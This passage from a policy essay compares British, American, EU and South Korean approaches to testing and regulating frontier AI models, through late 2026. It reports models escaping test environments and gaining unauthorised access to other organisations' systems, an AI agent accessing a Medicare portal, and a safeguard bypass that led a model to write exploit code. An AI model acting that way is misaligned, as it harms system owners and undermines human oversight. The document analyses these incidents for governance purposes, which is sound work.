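Ministers and staff played down the change. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, promised that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI's effects on society, objected that the government had "explicitly cut out" bias from the institute's scope. He accepted that national security was an essential duty but feared that nobody would now deal with a range of harms that ministers had promised to address.

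Kyle and Birtwhistle could both be right. The scientists testing models for weapons knowledge carried on as before, while people worried about discriminatory software lost a body that might have taken up their concerns. The narrower remit probably helps a tester that relies on companies' agreement. A company and a government both want to stop a model from helping someone make poison, but they are much more likely to disagree about whether its answers are fair.

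Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and abolished DSIT on his first day in office. According to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, a fact sheet from 22 July, AISI moves to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, along with responsibility for AI strategy and for the use of AI in the public sector. An AI Taskforce in the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet drives the overall strategy, with support from a prime ministerial adviser on AI.

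DSIT's science and innovation work joined the business department, which became the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST). The culture department took over telecoms, online safety and the Government Digital Service, which builds and modernises online public services. While AISI's model testing is moving to the centre of government, the Investment Security Unit, which screens takeovers, is leaving the Cabinet Office for BIST, whose main purpose is growth.

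The minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, now attends cabinet and holds a post that spans the Cabinet Office and BIST. Raconteur reports that these two departments also share governance of the £500 million Sovereign AI fund. If a company backed by the fund builds a model that worries AISI's testers, the minister will have an interest in both the investment and the testing.

The government justified these changes mainly by growth. Downing Street argued that spreading DSIT's functions would make technology part of every department's economic work, and Jonathan Reynolds, who runs BIST, said it would bring technology closer to industrial policy. The fact sheet describes AISI's move as part of a plan to speed up AI adoption across the civil service and gives no security reason for it. There is one, though, because testers who find something alarming should now have a shorter route to the prime minister.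 But they also work for the department in charge of getting officials to use AI, which may not welcome a finding that would slow the rollout.

The Institute for Government, a think tank, thinks the reorganisation was a mistake. Dunlop, in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, argues that DSIT had only just recovered from the disruption of its creation. New computer systems, the alignment of salaries and lost productivity can bring the cost of such changes to hundreds of millions of pounds. The AI minister used to have the support of one department and now has the support of parts of two, neither of which contains the Government Digital Service or the AI incubator. Dunlop also doubts that being at the centre of government brings influence, because the Digital Service struggled to modernise government when it was in the Cabinet Office. If DSIT lacked influence,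 she writes, Burnham should have backed it.

Others close to the work agreed. Matt Clifford, a former government adviser on AI, called the decision "a big mistake", and Hogarth warned that civil servants leave over random reorganisations. The disruption could last six months, according to industry estimates in Raconteur.

Hogarth's warning matters more for AISI than it would for a regulator. A regulator that loses half its experts keeps its legal powers, and companies must still answer its requests. AISI has only its staff to rely on, and if they leave, developers have little reason to give their replacements early access to models. No statute protects the institute either, so ministers could move or close it by announcement unless Parliament passes the kind of AI law that some people want.

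Business reaction also complicates the investment argument. ITPro's *AI minister secures cabinet seat as DSIT merged with new business department* quotes Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, welcoming the minister's promotion but warning that the country "simply cannot afford a pause". Tom Glason of ScaleWise told Raconteur that founders and investors want "continuity and stability". Neither was complaining about regulation. A regime without statutory duties may attract investors at first, but they also care whether it will change within a year.

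### America's institute changes its name and purpose

The US Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute in the same month, November 2023, on President Joe Biden's instructions, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) traces today's testing to that period. The institute and its successor signed voluntary agreements with major developers to evaluate models before release.

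When Lutnick turned the AI Safety Institute into CAISI in June 2025, he complained that regulation and censorship had long operated "under the guise of national security". A staff notice from NIST (2025) described the new centre as industry's main point of contact in government for testing and joint research. The word "safety" is missing from both the new name and CAISI's current published list of tasks, which limits its security tests to "demonstrable risks". In 2023 the Commerce Department had wanted the institute to develop standards for authenticating AI-generated content and to study AI's known impacts. The new remit dropped that work and added assessing rival countries' models and defending American companies against foreign regulation.

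The agreements with developers survived even though the new administration disliked most of Biden's AI policy, which is some evidence in favor of testing by agreement. A president who had promised to deregulate could easily keep an institute that companies found useful, but one with the power to block releases would have been an obvious target.

CAISI's leadership has been less stable. In April 2026 the administration changed its mind about appointing a former Anthropic researcher as director and chose Chris Fall instead. Fall resigned in July after three months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Like AISI, CAISI depends on personal relationships with companies, which each new director has to rebuild.

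### The executive order of June 2026

By spring 2026 the administration wanted a more formal process for reviewing new models, but its officials disagreed about how strict to make it. They reportedly considered mandatory reviews before dropping the idea (Roll Call, 2026). A May draft order included a voluntary review period of 90 days, but the White House withdrew it after David Sacks, its former "AI czar", urged the president to reconsider, according to a Politico report cited by the law firm King & Spalding. PBS reports that Trump cancelled a signing event with technology executives, saying he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead" over China. On 2 June, without a ceremony, he signed Executive Order 14409, which cut the review period to a maximum of 30 days.

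The process starts with a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cyber agency, CISA, develop it together, and the director of the NSA decides how high a model must score to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask the government whether a model in progress meets that threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together.

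The order is meant to give defenders a head start. Suppose a new model is unusually good at finding flaws in the software that runs water pumps. The government would see it first, and selected partners could then use it to find and repair those flaws before the developer sells access to everyone. The order also sets up a Treasury-led clearinghouse to check the software flaws that AI finds and coordinate repairs. It directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate.

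The process is lighter than it first appears. Thirty days is an upper limit, so a company that offers two days is still within the terms of the order. The benchmark measures only cyber capability, so a model with dangerous knowledge of biology but modest hacking skills wouldn't be covered. The order expressly rules out using the process to create a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. It gives NIST's director a consulting role, through the commerce secretary, but doesn't name CAISI, although Davis Wright Tremaine suggested that the new process might build on CAISI's existing evaluations.

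Officials finished the detailed framework by their deadline of 1 August, 60 days after the order, which supports the claim that agreements are quicker than laws. But *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using them. The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and had not been published by mid-October.

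Leaked details of the framework showed that open models would be exempt (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, 2026). Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), said the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models such as Kimi K3. He has a point, since a Chinese laboratory has little reason to send its unreleased work to the NSA. But the exemption also covers American open models, for which testing before release matters most because their developers can't withdraw them afterwards.

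Secrecy also creates a problem for newcomers. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes a coalition from the left and right that wants the government to publish the framework, and reports that the preview largely left out open-source developers. A large company that has read the rules can plan a launch around them, while a start-up and its investors have to guess whether its next model will be covered.

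A more basic criticism is that the process may not be voluntary. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it voluntary "in name only". Brookings reports that the same administration has told Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two of its models, and a company that saw this may not feel free to turn down an invitation from the NSA. If so, the trust argument fails, because it relies on the tester being unable to hurt the company. Developers would face much of the pressure of regulation without the published rules and rights of appeal that normally come with it. While the framework stays secret, it is hard for outsiders to judge how much pressure developers feel.

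### The White House Accord

During the summer several developers admitted that their models had broken out of tests. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and OpenAI and Meta disclosed incidents of their own. The administration responded with another agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed on 29 September. The companies are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord in detail.

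"Super intelligence" in the accord's title means AI in general, not machines that outthink people (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). On the same day as the accord, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official use. NIST's draft guide to "SI-driven uplift", for example, covers the same uplift studies that testers ran before the order. In American documents from after September 2026, "SI" is best read as AI unless the text clearly says otherwise.

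Under the accord, each company accepts four layers of control. First, it monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend) during training and use, and makes sure they don't hack into other systems. Second, an internal team checks that this monitoring works. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment. Fourth, an independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure staff fix the problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards.

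Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing". The accord creates no legal duties, though it leaves open the possibility that the government will later put its measures into law. Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters that the accord was only "a start".

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each company must form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it must have minimum internal standards for those controls in place. The last commitment is softer, as each company "will aim to" have its board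 committee meet by the end of January to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

These dates make it possible to tell when a company has broken its commitment, which was difficult in September. By New Year's Day, anyone can ask Meta or SpaceX for the name of its auditor. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing, and the companies hire them. Companies also hire their own financial auditors, but the law requires those audits and can penalise careless auditors. An AI auditor under the accord has no comparable legal duty and, because the work is so new, may also lack an agreed standard to apply.

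### How the British and American designs differ

Both countries depend on developers' consent for access to closed models, but the United States has more ways of getting it. CAISI has its own agreements with developers, the June order adds a separate route through the NSA, and most of the leading companies are American. AISI has to ask foreign companies for access, which makes Britain's position more fragile than its reputation suggests. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) asks whether the unpublished American framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, AISI could lose early access to the models it most needs to test, however good its relations with the companies. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 offers little reassurance because it concerned a Chinese model whose weights were about to become public.

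The two institutes need similar staff but face different constraints. CAISI works in small teams of software engineers, AI researchers, measurement scientists and specialists in cyber and biological security. It has offices in Washington and San Francisco, so some of its staff are close to the leading laboratories. According to NIST, it employs only US citizens, which makes security clearances simpler but excludes the many AI researchers in America who are not citizens. AISI's more immediate problem is keeping its staff while their department is being dissolved.

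AISI publishes more than CAISI about what the best models can do, including estimates of how quickly their cyber skills are improving. CAISI's published assessments have mostly concerned Chinese models. In June 2026, Budd wrote to the White House about reports that officials had told the centre to stop publishing its findings. He asked that it be allowed to continue because open results help other researchers and warn businesses away from unsafe Chinese products. The centre has since published its work on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so any ban was either partial or short. NIST also continues to release the centre's guidance on testing methods. But the benchmark used to decide which American models are covered is classified, and Budd understood the order to let the NSA's director decide when developers and researchers may see the assessments.

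When testing is by agreement, a company will share more if it knows that the results will stay private, but the public then has to trust both the company and the tester. AISI's aggregated trends are a reasonable compromise because they show the public how fast the danger is growing without exposing every weakness in a particular product, though they are less useful to a hospital deciding whether to buy that product.

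The findings also go to different recipients. In Britain they go to the developer, to ministers and to security agencies such as the NCSC, and AISI now reports through the department that runs AI strategy. In the United States the classified cyber results go first to the agencies that defend government networks and infrastructure, while CAISI's unclassified work stays in the Commerce Department. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force that oversees the accord, but the accord sends the outside auditor's report to a committee of the company's board, which decides with management what to fix.

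## The case for security duties written into law

In September 2026 the White House asked American AI companies not to give Britain's AISI their new models until US agencies had reviewed them. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that access resumed after 17 days. The companies broke no British law by complying, because AISI has never had the power to demand access to a model. Supporters of legal security duties think this lack of power is the basic fault of voluntary testing. They also argue that a tester who finds a danger needs some way to act on it, and that published rules are fairer to companies than sudden orders.

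### Access that depends on goodwill

AISI had trouble getting access to models before 2026. In 2024, Computer Weekly reported that a Commons committee was concerned by reports that some developers had not let the institute test their models before release, despite agreeing to at the Bletchley Park summit. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, from September 2026, cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. Burnham then had to answer questions about it in the Commons.

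A seventeen-day interruption is short for most government work, but it could take up all the time between a model's completion and its launch. After the launch, both AISI and attackers can use the model like any other customer.

A British statute wouldn't have settled the matter by itself. The unreleased models are on servers that American companies control, and a British court can't easily order a San Francisco laboratory to hand one over. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) accepts that firms based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, beyond the reach of British law. Parliament could, however, make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. A company that wanted to cooperate with AISI could then tell the White House that it had a legal duty to do so, and one that refused testing would have to give up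 its British customers. That is better than relying on goodwill, but a company could still have to choose between the demands of the two governments.

### Acting on what a test finds

Suppose AISI finds, two days before a launch, that a model will guide a beginner through making a nerve agent. The developer's testers disagree, and the company wants to go ahead. AISI can warn ministers, and ministers can call the chief executive, but no British law on frontier models lets anyone delay the launch.

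The Commons committee, which published its report on 18 November, treats this as one of ten gaps in British law. Several concern the period before release. The law doesn't define which harms or levels of risk are unacceptable, and it gives officials no right to obtain a model. It doesn't require evidence of safety before release or independent checks on a company's safety claims, and it has too few controls on how companies train, contain and use models internally. After release, developers have no duty to report incidents and the government has no power to halt deployment. The committee also wants stronger safeguards for releases that can't be reversed, such as open weights, and better protection for whistleblowers and people harmed by AI.

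American campaigners want much the same. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September 2026, published by ARI (2026), a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies asked Congress to let the government set enforceable safety standards, to require independent audits, and not to override stricter state laws. The voluntary audits in the White House Accord, signed two weeks later, fall short of these requests.

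Giving AISI the power to block a release would damage the trust that makes companies candid with it. Parliament could avoid some of this damage by keeping AISI as the tester and giving the power to a separate regulator or a minister. Engineers would still know that a bad result might reach the regulator, so they would probably share somewhat less. Whether that loss is worth accepting depends on how often a company would ignore a serious warning, and there is little public evidence on that.

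### Published rules or sudden orders

A government with no relevant statute may still intervene when a model alarms it. The White House's September request came with no published test that a company could have prepared for and no route of appeal. The American framework for reviewing new models was also secret at the time.

A company can read in a statute, in advance, which models are covered, what it must do and what happens if it refuses. It can respond before officials decide, and can challenge their decision in court. A statute can still use broad terms such as "adequate" protection, which leave a lot to officials' discretion, so it reduces arbitrary decisions only if legislators are fairly specific.

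### Which models the EU regulates most strictly

The European Union has gone furthest in writing such duties into law. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. These rules apply to any developer that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based, but the Act excludes AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

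The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for risks from the most capable models that could spread widely through the EU's economy and society. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if the developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations to train it. A floating-point operation is one basic calculation, such as a multiplication. For a standard language model, engineers estimate the total with a simple formula:

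C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the training compute, N is the number of weights the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens in the training run. Training a model with 200 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just above the threshold.

Under the formula, a capable model might also fall below the threshold, because many recent models use only a small fraction of their weights for each token. A model with a trillion weights that uses 32 billion at a time, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would need about 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a third of the threshold. Developers must also count the compute for later training and for generating artificial training data, so the final figure could be considerably higher.

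A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Since companies plan large training runs well in advance, the Commission may hear about a model before it exists. The developer can argue that its model is an exception that doesn't pose systemic risk, and the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It considers factors such as benchmark results, training data and the number of users.

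### What the Act requires of developers

Every provider of a general-purpose model has some paperwork to do, including a policy on copyright and a public summary of the training data. Providers of models with systemic risk have four further duties:

- They must evaluate the model, including by attacking it as a hostile user would, and document the results.
- They must assess and reduce systemic risks across the EU.
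- They must keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.
- They must protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on, which includes guarding the weights against theft.

Open-weight developers are exempt from some of the paperwork, but not from these four duties if their model poses systemic risk.

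The Act leaves most of the detail to a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted in consultation with companies, researchers and campaigners. The Commission published it in July 2025. Under its chapter on safety and security, a company writes down how it will measure risk and what level it will accept. It examines each model for at least four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of control over the model. The company sends the AI Office a report on the model around the time of release and normally brings in outside evaluators.

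The Code also makes "without undue delay" more precise. A company has two days to make its first report of a serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious security breach such as the theft of weights. It has ten days if someone has died, and fifteen for other serious harm.

Companies must obey the Act whether or not they sign the Code. Signatories can use the Code to show that they comply, while other companies must persuade the Commission some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. This arrangement keeps some of the benefits of a voluntary agreement, because people who know the technology help to write the methods, but companies can't escape their duties by withdrawing.

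### What the Commission can do since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents and information from a provider. If these aren't enough to judge compliance, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The provider must give access to the model, which may include its source code.

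If the Commission finds a problem, it can require the provider to comply with its duties or reduce the risk. It can also restrict the model's availability in the EU or make the provider withdraw it. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the Commission can fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. Providers can ask the EU's Court of Justice to cancel or reduce a fine.

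These powers fill several of the gaps that the Commons committee found in British law. But the EU doesn't license models, so a company can release one without the Commission's approval, and harm may start before officials investigate. This is a reasonable compromise for a closed model, because the provider can switch it off when told to, but an order to withdraw an open-weight model wouldn't affect copies already downloaded.

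### The planned investigations and the research exemption

The first serious use of these powers may concern the summer's escapes from test environments. The Next Web, citing Euronews, reported that by mid-October the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Opening an investigation would not mean that the Commission had found a breach.

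Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't cover these incidents. It excludes research, testing and development on models before they go on the market, and its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research or prototyping before that point. On a plain reading, an unreleased model being tested falls under both exclusions.

The exclusion doesn't extend to testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and OpenAI didn't intend its models to leave the test environment. This definition weakens an argument the Commission could make, that an agent was being tested in real-world conditions once it had broken into another company's computers.

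A better argument relies on the models the companies were already selling. If an escaped agent ran on one of them or a version of one, the Commission could ask whether the provider had properly assessed and reduced that model's risks. Commission guidelines from July 2025 treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run, not its release. The duty to notify the Commission can also start before a model goes on sale, so legislators did mean some obligations to apply early. But guidelines can't widen the Act, and the Court of Justice would make the final decision on what it means.

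If the lawyers are right, European law is weakest where the summer's incidents happened. A company could use a dangerous model internally for months, perhaps to help build its successor, and the duties might not apply until it offered something to the public. Legislators could fix this by applying the duties on containment and incident reporting from the start of training. They would have to define a containment failure carefully, or researchers might hesitate to run the risky experiments that reveal such failures.

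### How Britain's plan to require testing lapsed

Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies" making the most powerful models. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, argues that the case for this is now much stronger. In 2024 the case rested largely on what future systems might do. Since then, Anthropic's Mythos has found thousands of previously unknown software flaws.

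The promise did not become law. In July 2025 an MP asked whether ministers would give AISI statutory powers. Feryal Clark, then a technology minister, replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI at the point of use (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). A medical regulator, for example, would check an AI tool that diagnoses patients. This works well for a product with one purpose, but no sector regulator is obviously responsible for a general model that can be used both to write poems and to attack a power station.

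Pressure to legislate grew during 2026. In a Lords debate on 4 June, recorded by Parallel Parliament (2026), one speaker urged ministers to put the government's AI principles on a statutory footing and quoted the Ada Lovelace Institute's view that the government's approach was "increasingly out of step with public attitudes". On 4 September, the chair of a parliamentary committee wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, about an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. In the letter, published by UK Parliament, the chair asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. On 18 September, the Guardian reported that the plan to require tests before launch had lapsed.

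Narayan told an audience at Labour's party conference that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and because its copyright law made training a frontier model illegal. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that he would therefore not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, said that Narayan was overstating the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a civil claim from the owners, which isn't the same as a ban. Even a ban on training in Britain would not cover models trained abroad and used in Britain.

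Narayan sounded more willing to legislate in his 12 October speech at Imperial College London, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). He called public safety a "non-negotiable priority" and promised that the government would "legislate wherever necessary". He recalled the factory inspectorate of 1833, which Parliament created because earlier laws protecting child workers had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. He concluded that the state needs expert institutions as well as laws, and offered AISI, with over a hundred technical specialists, as an example.

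The comparison helps his critics at least as much, because the factory inspectors had statutory backing and AISI doesn't. "Wherever necessary" also lets the minister decide when the need has arisen, so it commits him to very little.

### What AISI's directors told the prime minister

On 29 November, AISI's directors told Burnham that companies now use AI to build their next models and that there is evidence this is speeding up development (De Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They called it "highly uncertain" how far the process will go, including whether it could eventually lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI with no human involvement.

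On 30 November, Burnham read two passages to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions prime ministers. Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, reproduces the exchange. In the second, the directors said they believed, though again with high uncertainty, that if nothing changes, AI could improve faster than people's "ability to oversee and control" it, and that serious harm could result. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes a further passage, in which they wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that they saw "no reliable evidence" that these techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

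Woollacott (2026) reports in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* that the directors also cited the institute's doubling times for cyber skills and added that the strongest models since February have improved even faster.

The two passages that Burnham read out describe a danger but contain no request for new legal powers, leaving the remedy to ministers. They also make one of the committee's proposals harder to carry out. If nobody has reliable evidence that safety techniques will work on much stronger models, a law requiring proof of safety before release could block every such model. Some people would welcome that, but a Parliament that didn't want it would have to specify what weaker evidence would be enough, and would need AISI's help to do so.

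Burnham responded with four principles: people should be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong; developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check developers' work, possibly from inside the laboratories; and AI should serve good ends and be kept from bad actors. He wants the G20 countries to adopt a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's presidency in 2027, and he will chair a new cabinet committee on AI.

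Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee, pointed out that two of these principles match gaps on its list. But when he asked whether the laboratories would accept them, and mentioned that Anthropic had redacted much of an outside evaluator's published evidence, Burnham referred to his conversations with the companies. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, describes Burnham as asking developers to be transparent and "offering" them AISI's expertise, so the system remains voluntary for developers.

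The statement does promise legislation, though for other organisations. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would toughen the rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and extend them to data centres. The organisations it covers would have to report a serious attack within 24 hours. The bill makes sense as a defence, but it puts the legal burden on the likely victims. If an AI agent shut down a water company, the company would have to meet that deadline, while the agent's developer would still have no general duty to report what had gone wrong.

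### South Korea's combined law

Unlike Britain and the EU, South Korea promotes AI and regulates its risks in a single law, the AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026. The promotional part provides for state support of data centres, training data, research and start-ups, under a national plan that the government renews every three years. The act also gives the country's AI Safety Institute a basis in law, which Britain's AISI lacks.

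The safety duties apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. Developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, set up a process for monitoring and responding to incidents, and send the results to the science ministry. Other rules cover labels on AI-generated content and "high-impact" uses of AI in areas such as health care, energy and hiring. Large foreign companies without an office in South Korea must appoint a local representative.

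The science ministry can investigate and order a company to correct a breach, but the maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), a negligible sum for a frontier developer. The government also announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose any fines. The Act probably has more effect through its reporting duties and through companies' wish to stay on good terms with a government that also provides support.

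Combining the two aims requires legislators to consider growth and safety together, and it lets companies see what the state offers and what it expects. The drawback is that one ministry leads on both, so it may have to investigate a company it is also trying to attract. The EU reduces this problem by giving enforcement to the Commission, which has less at stake in any one country's national champion.

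Other governments are moving towards legal duties after incidents of their own. iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* reports that Australia's government proposed an AI safety regulator in November 2026, after an AI agent accessed a data portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

### Will the law keep up?

Opponents of legislation reply that AI changes too fast for it, and the EU's experience partly supports them. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before most people had heard of large language models. Legislators added rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared, and the Commission could not enforce them until more than five years after the proposal. A threshold based on training compute also becomes less useful over time, because increasingly ordinary models exceed it and dangerous ones may fall below it as engineers learn to get more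 from each operation.

The EU has anticipated part of this problem. The Commission can change the threshold without passing a new Act, and can update the Code more easily still. The Commons committee also wants regulation to become more flexible. Flexibility addresses the complaint about speed, but the more officials can change, the less companies can know about the rules in advance. A sensible division would fix the duties and rights of appeal in the statute and let experts revise the tests. The EU's Act gives ministers a partial example of whether such a law can last, though its enforcement powers are only four months old.

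### Who would enforce it?

A regulator also needs people who understand the models, and companies can pay them far more. Greg Clark, who chaired the Commons science committee in 2024, worried that British regulators had too few resources compared with the major developers. He still thought ministers should be ready to legislate quickly if regulators turned out to lack powers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that AISI has recruited top technical staff despite paying less than the private sector, so lower pay makes hiring difficult but not impossible.

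However, AISI's recruits joined a research institute. If Parliament turned them into inspectors, they would spend more time preparing evidence that could survive a legal challenge, and some might leave. A new regulator would have to compete with AISI for the same few people. The EU's power to appoint outside experts helps, though many of those experts may also work for the companies under investigation. Voluntary testing also needs these staff, so a shortage is a stronger reason to limit how many models a law covers than to have no law.

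### Would companies stay away?

Companies can also respond to a law by keeping their models out of the market. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release a model that handles images as well as text in the EU, and blamed unpredictable regulation. That dispute was mainly about data protection, not the AI Act, but it showed that a threat to withhold models is credible. Britain is more exposed than the EU because its market is smaller, with about 70 million people to the EU's 450 million. A British duty much stricter than the EU's would give a developer good reason to launch in Britain last.

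Withholding a model from Britain would deny the country its benefits. Hospitals and banks, for example, couldn't use it to find flaws in their own systems. They would gain little protection, because criminals abroad could still use the model to attack them. AISI might also lose its chance to test the model, since British conditions of sale wouldn't apply to a company that wasn't selling there.

Governments can reduce this risk by setting similar requirements. A developer that already prepares a safety report for the EU could send much of it to the British government with little extra work, and would gain less by avoiding either market. The Commons committee is now collecting evidence on a global convention on AI safety and security, and hopes Britain can help bring one about during its G20 presidency. A convention that included the United States would matter most, because American officials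 could then compel the leading developers directly.

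## The case for state control over access to the most capable models

People who favour state control think a government should have an established power to decide who uses the most capable models, and when. American officials have already restricted access without a convention or a new statute. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use its two newest models, and the company responded by switching both off for everyone.

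### Why a release might need the state's consent

Suppose a new model can find serious flaws in widely used software, thousands at a time. Once it is released, anyone with an account can look for previously unnoticed flaws in the programs that run banks, hospitals and power grids. Defenders have to repair every affected machine, because an attacker needs only one unrepaired machine. It therefore matters a great deal who gets the model first, and supporters of state control don't think a company should decide. The company earns money from a wide release and bears little of the cost of an attack. It also knows less than intelligence agencies do about which hostile groups are looking for such a tool.

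On this view, voluntary testing is too weak, and under a law like the EU's, officials might order a model's withdrawal only after an attacker has got what they wanted from it.

In *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, Mahmood (2026) explains the reasoning behind this view for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. He writes that releases of the best models "are now national security events". He argues that the government has to watch continuously for dangerous capabilities because nobody can predict when one will appear. He adds that attackers may keep a lasting advantage in some fields, since a new virus would probably cost far less to make than to defend against. He also thinks no major AI company could stop a capable foreign state from stealing its best model.

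Mahmood's proposals are milder than his account of the problem. He wants federal testing of frontier models, stronger controls on chips and cloud computing, and plans for responding to AI-enabled attacks, but he doesn't propose licensing each release. He also rejects the "safetyism" of earlier policies. Four weeks later, the administration went further than he had proposed.

### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

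Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cyber security programme. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AISI and private testers had helped the company attack Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had approved the release.

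On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly warned senior officials that Amazon researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards. The model had then identified several software flaws and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so officials had reason to take the warning seriously.

Accounts of the next day differ. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in several calls with officials that the bypass was narrow. David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, said the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that he refused. A source familiar with Anthropic said the company was given 90 minutes to withdraw Fable 5 and had not been told of a security threat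 before then. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a source close to the company denies that Anthropic ever refused to fix anything.

The letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. Anthropic needed a licence before giving either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in San Francisco. Lutnick wrote that he feared the models could reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, and he threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobedience. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality as they logged in, so it disabled both models worldwide that evening. Its older models stayed available.

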